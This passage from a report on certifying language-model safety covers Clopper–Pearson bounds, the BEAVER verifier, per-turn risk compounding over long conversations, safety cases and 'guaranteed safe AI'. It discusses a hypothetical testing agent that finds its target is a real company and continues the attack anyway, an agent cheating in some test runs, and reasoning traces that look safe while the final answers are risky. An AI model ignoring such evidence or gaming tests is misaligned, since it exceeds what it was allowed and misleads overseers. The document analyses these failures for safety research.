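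Rare harms need far more samples. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability. If none of n replies to a prompt is harmful, the probability p of a harmful reply satisfies

p ≤ 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

with confidence 1 − α. After 1,000 harmless replies, the limit at 99 per cent confidence is 0.53 per cent. A model that receives this prompt a million times might still give about 5,300 harmful replies. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 5.3 million harmless replies.

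For a single prompt, a verifier can avoid sampling because the network supplies the exact probability of each token. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores the most probable replies first and keeps three totals: the probability of replies that pass a fixed check, of replies that fail it, and of everything still unexplored. If these are 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25, the probability of an acceptable reply is certain to lie between 0.60 and 0.85. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "risky" if that probability is below 0.9, so this prompt is risky because even the upper bound is below the threshold.

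They drew 300 prompts for each of three tasks from a distribution that mixes ordinary test requests with hostile instructions. The table shows the results for toxic language, using a separate classifier as the oracle.

| Model | Parameters | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 262 | 0 | 38 |
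| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 279 | 1 | 20 |

The certificate for Qwen3-4B starts from the 54 risky prompts, which are 18 per cent of the sample. The lower end of the 95 per cent interval is the share L at which a sample of 300 would contain 54 or more risky prompts only 2.5 per cent of the time:

Σ C(300, k) × Lᵏ × (1 − L)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed from k = 54 to 300

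The solution is about 0.138, so at least about 14 per cent of the prompts in the distribution are risky. For the upper limit, the 104 undecided prompts must also be counted as risky, which makes 158 out of 300 and gives a limit of about 58 per cent. On this evidence, an authority that tolerates risky replies to 10 per cent of such prompts could reject the model, but one that tolerates 30 per cent could neither approve nor reject it.

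The method required replies to stop after 16 or 32 tokens, about a sentence, and the computation needed rises steeply with length. The certifier also needs the model's token probabilities, which the public usually cannot get for commercial products. The guarantee concerns the share of prompts in one chosen distribution, but an attacker can pick the worst prompt and send it repeatedly.

Long conversations weaken guarantees further. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 0.95, whatever came before, the probability that all 20 turns of a conversation are safe is at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) obtains a bound about twice as high by analysing how conversations move between groups of similar states. Agents may take many more steps, and even at 0.999 per step, multiplying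 the probabilities gives a bound of about 37 per cent for 1,000 steps.

Wadhwa and colleagues also checked a common form of explanation, the reasoning that some models write before they answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security check, the final answer was still certifiably risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for another. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have approved these answers.

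### Behavioural tests and safety cases

Evaluators usually judge language models by their behaviour, using benchmarks and red teams. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that such tests observe only a few sampled replies, so two runs of the same evaluation can lead to different conclusions about a model's safety. Testers can reduce this problem by repeating each test many times. With agents, they can repeat complete tasks and count how often the agent breaks a rule.

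These tests examine behaviour that matters to users, on models far beyond what any verifier can handle. Their weakness is the choice of scenarios. Suppose a test has 20 scenarios, with the same number of runs in each, and an agent cheats in 1 per cent of all runs. It might cheat in about 1 per cent of runs in every scenario, or in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the others. The 2023 survey cites a recommendation that providers publish raw results as well as summary scores, which would let an inspector distinguish these cases. More runs would reduce the uncertainty about the 20 scenarios, but not about tasks unlike any of them.

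A developer can combine test results with other evidence in a safety case. The 2023 survey calls for engineering methods that cover a language model's whole development, so that developers can build such cases for safety-critical uses. It also calls for industrial standards, because regulations alone do not specify what to measure.

A safety case can also rely on the systems around the model. For example, a developer could cut off an agent's internet access or install a central switch that stops its output. An engineer can measure how fast the switch works without understanding the model, but the switch helps only if someone notices a problem and orders its use. Certification, as the Huang survey uses the term, would also require an outside authority to examine and accept the safety case.

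### An agent that ignores the evidence

Agents can fail in ways that no limit on input changes would capture. Suppose testers ask an agent to break into a computer system and tell it that the system is simulated, but a misconfiguration has connected the agent to the internet. The agent finds signs that its target belongs to a real company, discounts them and continues the attack.

Local robustness would not prevent this, because the agent ought to change course when it finds the evidence. A few lines of evidence are a small change to an input that contains the long record of an agent's work, so a model trained to be robust to every small change might be even more likely to ignore them.

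A more useful requirement would compare two runs that differ only in the evidence about whether the target is real, and specify that the agent must stop when the target is real. Like monotonicity, this is a hyperproperty, but it is much harder to write down than monotonicity's single inequality because evidence that a computer system belongs to a real company can take countless forms.

The failure was partly in the network configuration. With the right configuration, the agent could not have reached the internet, whatever it believed, and engineers can check a network configuration by conventional means. In a fault tree, this accident requires both an open connection and a reckless agent. A safety case that covered only the agent would leave out the network configuration, which is the easier of the two safeguards to put in place.

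### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a much more ambitious form of verification. Their co-authors include Sanjit Seshia, who catalogued specifications for neural networks, and Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *Reluplex*. The proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
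- A specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check.

A car that must stop before an obstacle gives a simple illustration. Suppose the world model says that the brakes respond within half a second and then slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs at most

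20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 50 metres

A controller that brakes whenever an obstacle is 50 metres away therefore meets the specification. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, so it would need 110 metres to stop. The proof would still be correct, but the car would crash because the world model was wrong.

A proof establishes facts about symbols, and these carry over to the physical world only as far as the model of that world is accurate. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that the most serious threats from AI involve processes too complex to model accurately, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions completely. Verifying a system that gives advice about biology, for example, would require a model of living bodies and of what people do with the advice.

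Dalrymple and colleagues accept an imperfect world model, which can include uncertainty. For example, an engineer could allow for ice and accept a car that always keeps 110 metres away from obstacles. They rank possible world models from none, through learned simulators, to models that people can audit. They expect weaker versions to be useful in limited settings. A monitor could compare the world model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler system when the two differ.

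This reply works well for brakes, where engineers know the relevant quantities and can choose cautious limits. It is much less convincing for a general agent, because a model that allowed for everything people and computers might do would rule out almost every action. An ordinary mistake could also make a proof irrelevant. A world model of the misconfigured test would probably describe an isolated simulation, so a valid proof based on it would not cover the real systems the agent could reach.

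### Proofs about software that a model writes

Language models can also help verify other software. The 2023 survey mentions research that uses them to write code and to turn informal requirements into formal specifications. This could save a lot of work, since verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts about 20 person-years.

When a language model writes a proof about software, the proof does not verify the model itself. For example, a model might prove that a software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A separate program can check the proof, so nobody needs to trust the model's judgement. But the proof does not show that the library does what its users want, and it gives no information about what the model will do in its next task.

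Making proofs about software easier to produce would not answer Dickson's objection to world models, because the physical world, unlike a library's code, comes with no precise description of what it does. A manufacturer could still use these proofs to keep a language model out of a safety-critical product. The model would write a braking controller and a proof, a checker would confirm the proof, and only the controller would go into the car. An authority could then assess the controller as conventional software. This would not work for an agent that acts directly on the world, because there is no finished program to check before it acts.
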